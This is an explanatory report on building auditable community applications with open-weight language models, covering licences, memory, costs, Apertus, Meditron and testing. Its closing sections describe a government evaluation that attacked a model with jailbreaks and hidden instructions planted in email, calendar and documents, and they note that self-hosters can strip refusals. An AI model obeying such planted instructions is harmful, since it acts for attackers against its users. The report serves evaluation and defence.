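# Open-weight language models as a basis for community-built, auditable applications, and their safety trade-offs

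## What is an open-weight model, and what does an application built on one consist of?

An open-weight language model is an AI model for text whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Claude and the main ChatGPT models are instead hosted services. Their developers keep the weights on their own computers, and the public uses the models through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

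Volunteers, associations, universities and public bodies build software on open-weight models partly because nobody can switch their copy off. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability, modifiability, privacy, security and control among adopters' reasons, and attributes much of the recent growth to cost. (The Initiative is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.)

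Most of the sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and others download them. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced Nvidia's agreement to buy the company, reported more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications in September 2026. Those figures are rounded, and the ones for datasets and applications look low. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* reported 2.96 million model repositories in August, but a million datasets and 1.44 million Spaces, the small applications that Hugging Face hosts.

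Few of these models are widely used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Each of those models had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. (Hugging Face (2026) gives the same percentage for just 200 models, apparently a misreading of that sample.) Many applications are hosted outside Hugging Face. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that 167,959 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, load a model from Hugging Face. Only 66,819 of them had received even one star, which users give to show interest.

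### From weights to text

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers, and in each layer the computer multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. At the end comes a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

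pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for each new token. This process is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

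Training sets the weights. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a community project starts from someone else's weights. Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, or reward it for outputs that people prefer.

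A community can continue that training itself by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights, and so its behaviour. Some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples, generated by a stronger model. Methods that need less computing power, such as low-rank adaptation, train a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged, but the resulting model may perform less well.

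Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, without retraining the model. The memory needed in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds about 20% for running the model, which brings the totals to roughly 19 and 5 gigabytes. The 4-bit version fits on many personal computers. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, which the paper estimated would take eleven Nvidia H100 processors, then about $25,000 each. Quantization can make a model's answers worse, by an amount that depends on the task.

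A system prompt is a set of instructions, written in ordinary text, that an application places before the user's message every time. It does not change the model's weights. The model processes the instructions along with the rest of its input, so they shift the probabilities of the next token but don't guarantee that the model obeys. Anyone who can edit the text can quickly change the application's behaviour.

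### Tiers of openness

Openness comes in degrees because developers decide separately whether to publish the weights, the code and the training data. A hosted service is the most closed arrangement that still lets outsiders use the model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without releasing its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights and usually the code for running them, but typically not the training code or data. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are examples.

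A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and recipe. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss project that publishes weights and code under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and identifies the version of every dataset it used. People who download the model from Hugging Face must still accept an acceptable-use policy first. BLOOM, an older model from the BigScience collaboration, also came with data and code, but its licence restricts how people may use it.

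Even when a developer publishes everything, outsiders cannot confirm that the training recipe produced the weights, because different chips round and add numbers in different orders, so rerunning the training produces slightly different weights. A fully auditable model lets others recompute its training steps with bit-for-bit identical results. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for a small model.

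Downloads have shifted towards less open models. Longpre and colleagues counted models of every type, including image generators, and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models more often than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition.

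### The Open Source Initiative's definition

"Open source" has had a fairly settled meaning for software since the late 1990s. For AI the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of a definition in 2024. An AI system qualifies if its terms let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Those freedoms are worth little without the materials, so the developer must also supply:

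- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

Many downloadable models don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI because they come as weights alone, without the training code or an adequate account of the data. Others fail because of their terms. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. According to the Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral lacked components, had incompatible terms, or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass under different licences. The Initiative describes these results as part of a learning process and does not certify models.

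A model may be labelled with a licence on its download page but lack the licence text, which contains the permission and its conditions. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three common permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked this text. The label alone leaves people who reuse a model unsure of their rights.

Security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that the definition makes no sense because it allows secret training data, which he considers the source code of a neural network (*AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, Schneier on Security). The Initiative replies that people modify a finished model mainly with code and weights. It adds that privacy and copyright law prevent developers from sharing some data, such as medical records, and that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The definition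 still requires developers to share the data they legally can, say where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail.

The Initiative has the better case when the goal is to adapt a model, since fine-tuning requires the weights and some code, and rarely the original data. Schneier's position is stronger for auditing, because an outsider cannot tell from even a careful description of a dataset whether a particular document was in it.

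### The parts of an application

A model file needs other components before it can answer questions. In a hypothetical example, a tenants' association wants a housing-rights assistant for its members. A few volunteers write the software in public and run an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model on one rented server. A member writes that the heating has been broken for three weeks and asks whether she may withhold rent.

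The **model file** holds the weights. The volunteers may well have downloaded a quantized copy from someone other than the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads of any publisher, at 16.4%, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

The **serving program** loads the weights into memory and computes the answer one token at a time. Its settings include the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. vLLM is a widely used open-source example.

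The association's **system prompt** tells the model to answer only questions about local housing law, quote the passage it relies on, and refer anyone with a court date to a human adviser.

The volunteers keep statutes and the association's own leaflets in the **document store**. A search program finds the passages closest to the member's question and adds them to the text sent to the model. When the law changes, the volunteers replace a document without changing the model's weights.

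**Tools** are functions the model can request, such as a calculator for notice periods or a booking form for the advice desk. The model only writes the request as text, and ordinary code carries it out and returns the result.

**Interface.** The member types into a web page, which can also show warnings and the sources of an answer.

The server logs each question, the passages it retrieved, the prompt version and the answer. Volunteers need these records to find mistakes. The logs are also the most sensitive data the association holds, because they contain names, addresses and details of disputes with landlords.

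If the assistant wrongly tells the member to stop paying rent, the weights are only one possible cause. The leaflet may be out of date, the search may have missed the relevant statute, or the prompt may be badly worded. The volunteers can fix all of those without retraining the model.

### Who controls which part

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between local hosting, self-hosting and managed hosting. Local hosting uses one's own hardware, self-hosting can also use rented cloud machines, and in managed hosting another organisation runs the infrastructure. The tenants' association self-hosts, but it could instead pay a provider to run the same open model, or use a closed one.

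| Part | Association hosts the model | Provider runs an open model | Provider runs a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Association chooses, keeps and can alter it | Provider chooses the running copy; association can download the weights and move | Provider alone holds it, and can change or withdraw it |
| Serving program | Association | Provider | Provider |
| System prompt | Association | Association; provider may add instructions | Association; provider may add instructions |
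| Document store | Association | Association, but retrieved passages go to the provider | Association, but retrieved passages go to the provider |
| Tools | Association | Association, except any the provider supplies | Association, except any the provider supplies |
| Interface | Association | Association | Association |
| Logs | Association | Association, and possibly the provider | Association, and possibly the provider |

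The association controls much of the application whichever option it chooses. If it hosts the model itself, it also controls the model file, the serving program and the only set of logs. But the volunteers then have to maintain a server, and the cloud company that owns the machine could still end the rental, though they could load the same file elsewhere. Paying a provider to run an open model is a middle course. Its main attraction is that the association can move its prompt and documents to another host of the same weights.

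Custody of the data also has a safety drawback. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observes that it is harder to monitor use and misuse of models that people run themselves than of models available only through an API or website. Someone using the same weights for fraud would have the same privacy as the member with the broken heating.

### What "auditable" can mean

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. People who call a community application auditable usually mean something looser, and may mean any of several activities.

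One is inspecting the parts. Any member with the patience can read the assistant's system prompt, code and leaflets and notice that a deposit rule is out of date. Members can also inspect the weights, but they would learn much less from them because the weights are eight billion unlabelled numbers.

Testing behaviour doesn't require access to the parts. A housing lawyer could write 200 questions with known answers and score the replies from a closed model as well as an open one. But a test of a hosted service may measure more than the model, because the interface can include content filters, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. The provider may also change the model the following week.

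Anyone with a model's weights can try to reproduce an answer by asking the same question with the same settings, but repeating the training requires more. The Open Source Initiative notes that auditors without the training code or intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) cannot replicate a model's development, and so struggle to find where a bias entered.

A public change history, with a name and date on every edit, shows who changed the prompt, code and documents. The model's own ancestry, from training data through base model and fine-tune to quantized copy, is harder to trace. Jewitt and colleagues looked at cases where the upstream files included proper licence texts and copyright notices. Only 27.59% of models kept the notice from their dataset, and only 5.75% of applications kept the notice from their model. Copyright notices are a small part of a model's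 history, but licences require people to pass them on, so records that nobody has to keep are probably preserved no more often.

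## What makes an open-weight model suitable for a community project?

The tenants' association can replace an outdated leaflet in an afternoon, but replacing the model takes longer because the volunteers have to adjust the prompt and retest the whole assistant. Before choosing a model, they need to know how well it does their task, which languages it can do it in, what its licence allows, what hardware it needs and what it will cost. They also need decent documentation and some assurance that nobody can withdraw or alter the version they use.

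### Ability at the task

A model's name and general reputation don't reliably predict how well it will do a particular job. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* ranked six models at translating medical text from French to English. Phi4, a general-purpose Microsoft model, came first. A version of Phi4 fine-tuned for medicine came last because the fine-tuning had limited its output to 1,000 tokens, too few for long documents.

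The closest real case to the housing-rights assistant is ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions using the City of Zurich's web pages. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, runs one version on GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, and another on the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5. In August 2026, Liip asked both the same 20 questions, and its software scored each answer from 1 to 6. According to *Apertus 1.5*, Luna averaged 5.15 and Apertus 4.70. Luna did better on six questions, Apertus on two, and they tied on twelve.

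The gap was wider in faithfulness, Liip's term for how closely an answer sticks to the retrieved documents. Luna scored 0.80 and Apertus 0.61. This is the more worrying result for legal information, because a member who relies on a fluent answer that departs from the statute could lose her home.

But the two versions also differed in how they retrieved text. To control costs, Liip gave Apertus 16,000 tokens of retrieved text and Luna 32,000, and the Apertus version used a different search model. When asked how old Zurich is, Apertus scored 6 in German and 2 in English, which Liip attributes mainly to the search model's trouble matching English questions to German pages. Apertus also declined to name the mayor because the name wasn't in the passages it received, and a housing lawyer would probably prefer that to a guess.

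Twenty questions give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers acceptably. If a model gives acceptable answers to a share p of n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Apertus gave 17 acceptable answers out of 20, or 85%, with a margin of about 16 percentage points. With the same score on 200 questions, the margin would be about 5 points. The association's lawyer should therefore write the 200 test questions before anyone picks a model, and include some whose answers are not in the documents.

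### Languages

About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, and the data covers more than 1,800 languages, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. That doesn't mean the model writes all of them well. The better evidence comes from people who use it for a particular language. The Swiss canton of Ticino replaced Mixtral with Apertus for translating administrative documents in its own data centre, as EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes. (EPFL is the federal technology institute in Lausanne, one of the model's developers.)

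A language community can also improve a model. The umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers says its translation system helped improve Apertus's Romansh, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article in the trade magazine persoenlich.com.

The association should test each language its members use, and test the search program as well as the model. Zurich's age shows why.

### What the licences allow

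MIT and Apache 2.0, the two most common permissive licences, let a community fine-tune, quantize, redistribute and charge for a model without publishing the changes. MIT requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they changed. Unlike MIT, which doesn't mention patents, it grants a patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent.

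Other licences allow modification but limit what people may do with the result.

| Terms | Example | Changing the model | Passing it on | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | Allowed | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | None |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss | Allowed; mark changed files | Include the licence and existing notices | None |
| Llama 4 licence | Llama 4 | Allowed; a new model's name must begin with "Llama" | Include the licence and display "Built with Llama" | Acceptable-use policy; companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission |
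| Gemma terms | Gemma 3 | Allowed; mark changed files | Bind recipients to the same use restrictions | Prohibited-use policy |
| BigScience RAIL | BLOOM | Allowed | Bind recipients to the same use restrictions | List of banned uses |

These limits can rule out respectable projects. BLOOM's licence bans using the model to give medical advice, so a clinical assistant built on BLOOM would breach it. The Llama 4 licence gives no rights to organisations based in the European Union, because Llama 4 models handle images as well as text. A tenants' association in Berlin could use someone else's product built on Llama 4, but could not run the model on its own.

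Use restrictions give a developer legal grounds to act against an abuser it can identify. They do little against people who ignore licences, and volunteers must pass on terms they cannot enforce. An Apache 2.0 or MIT licence is much simpler for a community project that expects others to copy its work.

The licence can change between versions of a model. Google released Gemma 3 under its own terms and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. A download page can also add conditions. To download Apertus 1.5 from Hugging Face, people must accept a usage policy and share their email address and username with the developers, according to the model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*. The model's Apache 2.0 licence contains no such policy, so it is unclear how far the policy binds someone who gets the weights elsewhere.

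### Memory for the weights and the conversation

The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. The second figure is consistent with the setup in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, which ran Meditron3, a medical model based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

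The remaining memory holds the conversation. For every token it has read or written, a model stores two sets of intermediate results, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with the length of the text:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

Heads are parallel units within a layer, and head size is how many numbers each one stores per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. It therefore stores 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. Apertus 8B has the same dimensions.

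If the housing assistant retrieves as much text as Liip's Apertus version, each question occupies about 16,000 tokens, or 2.1 gigabytes of cache. Ten questions at once would need 21 gigabytes, five times as much as the 4-bit weights. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes could hold the 4-bit model and the cache for about nine such questions. One conversation at Apertus 1.5's maximum length of 262,144 tokens would take 34 gigabytes, more than the card has.

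The same calculation explains why public services rent machines that look far too big. CUDO Compute's *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* describes running Apertus 70B on a server whose eight processors had 94 gigabytes of memory each, or 752 in all. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves 612 for the cache. The model has 80 layers, so its cache needs 327,680 bytes per token. The remaining memory could therefore hold at most about 115 conversations of 16,000 tokens each.

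The easiest remedy is to retrieve fewer passages. Some newer models also need less cache. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, released five small ones in November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents them as tools for research and experimentation. Four out of every five layers use a method whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. For 64,000 tokens, the largest model needs 1.55 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes), compared with 7.50 for a conventional design of the same size, according to *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026).

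Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion for each token. That makes it fast, but the server must still hold all 117 billion in memory.

### Cost

Open weights are free to download, but they can be expensive to run. Liip paid about four times as much per token for Apertus 70B at a Swiss host as for GPT-5.6 Luna on Microsoft's cloud.

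Renting a whole machine makes sense only if people keep it busy. Public AI, a non-profit that offers Apertus to the public, planned on about $124,000 in cloud credits for 24 processors over three months (*Behind the scenes*, 2026). If the processors ran continuously, that is about $2.40 per processor-hour, so one processor would cost the association about $1,700 a month.

If members ask 500 questions a month at 16,000 tokens each, they will use 8 million tokens a month. The rare-disease researchers paid about $112 for 22.5 million input tokens on GPT-4o. At that rate, the association's questions would cost about $40 a month, plus a little for the answers. At this volume, the association should recognize that what it spends on self-hosting pays for privacy and control.

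A small model narrows the cost gap because it can run without a graphics processor. Public AI runs the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on ordinary Intel server processors. It is harder to price the time volunteers must spend installing security updates and restarting the server when it fails, including on weekends.

### Documentation

The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, checks for a peer-reviewed paper, a model card (a page describing the model, its training and its limits), a datasheet describing the training data, and a packaged release. United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends the Model Openness Framework, which classifies releases by the components they include, as a common standard for public-interest AI.

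Volunteers will use the practical parts of a model card most. Apertus 1.5's card gives the commands for starting the model. It also states that the model cannot call tools while its optional "thinking" mode is on, which matters if the assistant needs a tool to calculate a notice period. At release in July 2026, the model needed modified versions of the usual serving software. The card listed dozens of benchmarks but no scores, which were left for a later technical report, so anyone choosing a model that month had to run their own tests.

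### Keeping the version in use

The developer can't alter or delete the copy the association has downloaded, but it can change or remove the files on the download page. The volunteers should therefore keep a backup and record exactly which version they tested.

Whether a project can lose the right to use a model depends on the licence. Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence. The MIT licence doesn't use those words, although people generally treat it as permanent. Meta can end the Llama licence if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. Gemma 3's terms let Google restrict uses it reasonably believes break the rules, though Google has no practical way to reach a file on somebody else's server.

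Keeping one version forever also has a drawback. Apertus's developers handle requests to delete personal data by changing their data filters and publishing new weights, and they strongly advise downloading these every six months. An association that never updates may keep running a model trained on data that someone has asked the developers to remove.

Updates can also make individual answers worse. Apertus 1.0 scored 6 on a question about the rules for Zurich's waste dump, but version 1.5 scored 3 because it replied with a question about what kind of waste the person meant. The volunteers should run their 200 questions on each new release and keep the old model file until the new one passes.

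### Choosing a model for the housing-rights assistant

The models that a small association could plausibly run differ most in size and in whether outsiders can see the training data. The memory figures below come from the formula and leave out the cache. OpenAI distributes gpt-oss at about 4 bits, so the model has no 16-bit entry.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 16 bits | Licence | Training data public? |
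|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 GB | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy at download | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy at download | Yes |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 64 GB | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 11 GB | – | Apache 2.0 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | – | Apache 2.0 | No |
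| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | 54 GB | Earlier small Qwen models used Apache 2.0; check this version | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 16 GB | 62 GB | Apache 2.0 | No |

The largest open-weight models are too big for the association's server. Mistral Large 4, whose weights were released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in "Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model". Its weights would take up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 are probably too big as well, since the earlier GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters and Kimi K2 had a trillion. Amazon released Ergo only on December 1, so it has had little independent testing. The Rundown AI's "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" compares it with Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, which are a poor guide to how well it would handle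 tenancy law. The association could pay a provider to run any of these models, but members' questions would then leave its server.

Olmo 3.1 is Ai2's update of its main model family, and the European Open Source AI Index links to its training data. Ai2 trained it mostly on English text, so it suits an association whose members all write in English. Olmicro is newer but consists of base models, which would need further training to follow the association's instructions. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss mostly on English text, and the smaller version is a good option if memory is limited.

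On this evidence, the association should start with Apertus 1.5 8B, unmodified, and test Gemma 4 31B alongside it. Apertus has public training data and the widest language coverage, and it leaves most of the memory on a 24-gigabyte card free for conversations. The document store supplies the text of housing law, so the model doesn't need to reproduce it from training.

One argument against Apertus is its faithfulness score in Liip's test of the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller version will probably do no better. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, the company behind Ticino's translation tool, told Swissinfo that Apertus still trails other open-weight models at tasks with several steps. Gemma might well do better on both faithfulness and these tasks, but at 4 bits it would leave only about 8 gigabytes of the card's memory for conversations.

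The volunteers should therefore decide in advance what result would make them switch. If both models answer about 80% of the 200 questions faithfully, a difference of 16 questions or more is unlikely to be chance. If Gemma leads by that much, they should use it, even though its training data is not public. They could reuse most of their prompt, documents and test questions.

### Public AI: Apertus as a public service

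An association that doesn't want to run a server could use Apertus through Public AI, where people can chat with the model for free and developers can connect their own applications. The service opened on September 2, 2025, the day the Swiss AI Initiative released the model. The Initiative brings together EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, none of which runs a round-the-clock public service. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that Public AI allocated over 115,000 processor-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries.

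Public AI is a small team under the legal umbrella of Metagov, another non-profit. Its *About us* page lists Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as funders. Governments, universities and companies donate much of the computing power. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) says that the service's funding, model selection and operating principles are open. It invites communities to decide on the system prompt for their country, but doesn't explain who can vote or how. It also describes plans for advertising, paid tiers and state contributions, any of which could change whom the service is accountable to.

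The public also has little say in how the model itself is governed. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, estimate that the computing for Apertus cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. Swiss public institutions paid for it, but the scientists chose to stay independent of political bodies. The scientists drafted the eleven-article charter that guides the model's answers, then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97% of its principles. Sanders and Schneier support the project but think a true public utility would accept more public oversight. But the scientists' independence also protects the model from political pressure.

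Public AI publishes the code for its website and application, but it filters requests with Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial Amazon product that checks for personal data, abuse and prohibited topics. Outsiders can read the code that connects Public AI to the filter, but they can't see how Amazon built it.

A community project also needs to check where its users' data goes. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, write that the Zurich installation kept users' data within Swiss jurisdiction. Yet Public AI, in its own account, reports that a significant share of its traffic went to partners in Austria and Germany, and CUDO's server was in Norway. Both accounts can be true, since the first describes one installation and the second the whole service. A tenants' association would have to ask where its members' questions would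 go.

Public AI mostly measured load. It planned for about 2,500 simultaneous users, using the launch of Llama 3 as a guide, and kept its processors 70–80% busy. The safety filter added 5–8% to response times. Jourdan and colleagues report thousands of active users a day but give no exact figures. They work for Amazon, Intel and Public AI, so they have an interest in the project looking successful. These measurements don't show whether the answers were right. Liip's test, for which Public AI and a Swiss company hosted Apertus, is better evidence on that.

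### Meditron: medical models that clinicians help to test

Meditron is a family of medical models from LiGHT, a laboratory at EPFL with partners at Harvard and at Ashoka University in India. The laboratory decides what to build, and clinicians take part through MOOVE, a platform where they write short, difficult patient cases and compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

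Lausanne's university hospital (CHUV) reports that 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 cases and made over 12,500 evaluations. The hospital used these cases and evaluations to adapt and assess a 70-billion-parameter model, and found improvements on 11 measures, including safety and clarity. It named the model Llama-3.1 Meditron-3-CHUV, a name that complies with Meta's licence.

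Older Meditron models were built on Llama, whose training data is undisclosed. The newest version uses fully open models such as Apertus and Olmo instead. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) published the weights, the code and all 533,888 training examples. They used gpt-oss-120b to generate most of the examples from medical exam questions, clinical guidelines and cases modelled on those from MOOVE, and to write the answers. Anyone can read every example, but part of Meditron's medical knowledge therefore comes from a model whose own training data is secret. The researchers leave a fully open replacement for this step to future work.

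Four clinicians substantially rewrote the instructions for generating the examples. They narrowed a draft instruction to avoid outdated treatments, because a treatment that is outdated in a rich hospital may be the right one where resources are scarce. They also removed phrasing that assumed an American setting.

In another check, one clinician read 60 examples from an early version and rejected ten. The researchers then changed the process to prevent the errors found, and had two AI models screen samples of the corpus. The models flagged about one example in ten, but they had caught only three of six known factual errors and one of four hallucinations.

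Apertus 70B's average score on five medical benchmarks rose from 48.35% to 54.56% after the training. MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model from Google with undisclosed training data, scored 63.75%. On HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers against criteria written by physicians, Apertus's score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. About half of that gain came from longer answers; adjusted for length, the score rose from 35.7% to 40.3%.

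EPFL announced that "every MeditronFO model outperformed its original base model", which is true of the unadjusted HealthBench scores. But three of the six models showed no clear change on the multiple-choice tests, and two did worse than their base models on HealthBench after scores were adjusted for length.

The researchers also automated MOOVE's comparisons by having AI models judge pairs of answers. They checked one judge on 576 pairs where all the clinicians had agreed. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On safety alone it was only 0.31, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with one another. A panel of three AI judges preferred the new Apertus model to its base on 89.7% of questions, counting ties as half, but preferred MedGemma to the new model on most questions.

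The most useful finding for other communities may be that four of the six models lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on a test of following instructions as a side effect of fine-tuning. A housing assistant depends on instructions in its system prompt to quote its sources and refer urgent cases to a person, so fine-tuning it on housing law could weaken those safeguards. This is a good reason for the association to leave Apertus unmodified and put the law in the document store.

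Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say that they have no evidence on patient outcomes and that the models are not intended for clinical use. LiGHT is preparing trials at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania to study when doctors follow the models' advice and how that affects patients.

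## What can outsiders check when only the weights are public?

If the tenants' association switched from Apertus to Gemma 4, it could no longer inspect the training data and would have only the weights and whatever Google chose to write about them. It could still test the model in two ways. A behavioural test gives the model text and scores the text it returns. An internal test examines the weights, or the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer.

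### Behavioural tests

The tester supplies a set of prompts, a system prompt and settings such as the temperature. People or another model then score the model's answers. The result is a rate, such as the share of answers that misstate the law.

Unlike a hosted service, a downloaded model stays the same and has no limit on requests. The association's lawyer can ask it the same 200 questions next year, or ask one question a thousand times to catch an error that appears in 1% of answers. Another group with the same file and settings can check her results.

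Testers who have the weights can also use inputs that an ordinary chat window doesn't accept. They can write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue, which is called prefilling. They can also remove the chat formatting so that the model simply continues a piece of text, or have it write the user's next message. These methods sometimes bring out behaviour that training suppresses in normal conversation.

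If a model passes all n test questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 questions, that is 1.5%. This bound only holds for questions similar to those in the test. If the model misbehaves only when a rare phrase appears, and no question contains that phrase, even 200,000 passes provide no evidence of how the model responds to it.

### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

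The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests both American and Chinese models. In July 2026 it evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier.

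CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so its results apply to the weights anyone can download rather than to Z.ai's hosted service. It used an 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. It checked its installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

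The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with openly malicious hacking. It also held up against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, even though CAISI picked the most effective of 30 public ones. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software and had no openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

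CAISI then tried to hijack the model by hiding an attacker's instructions in material it reads. It gave GLM-5.2 a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and used each of these three routes to try to make it carry out four malicious tasks. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI drew on succeeded. An automated system then devised attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The tailored attacks provide weaker evidence because they covered only one task and one route.

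The comparison with American models isn't quite equal, because in the safeguard and hijacking tests those models ran with their providers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any added filters. That is fair for someone deciding whether to host a model without adding protections, but part of the gap may come from the filters rather than the weights. CAISI tested only the unmodified model, and notes that people who host it themselves can remove its refusals.

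The assessment didn't test for political bias or censorship. In late 2025, CAISI measured this in another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% when asked in English. Those figures can't be applied to GLM-5.2, but they are a good reason to test a model in every language its users speak. A bias may also be harder to fix than to find. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove official narratives.

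Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but nobody outside CAISI can fully repeat its assessment of the model, because the agency keeps its hijacking test and its malicious and biological questions private. This stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also means outsiders have to trust a US government body's findings about a Chinese competitor.

### Internal tests

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record them, but hosted services generally don't reveal them.

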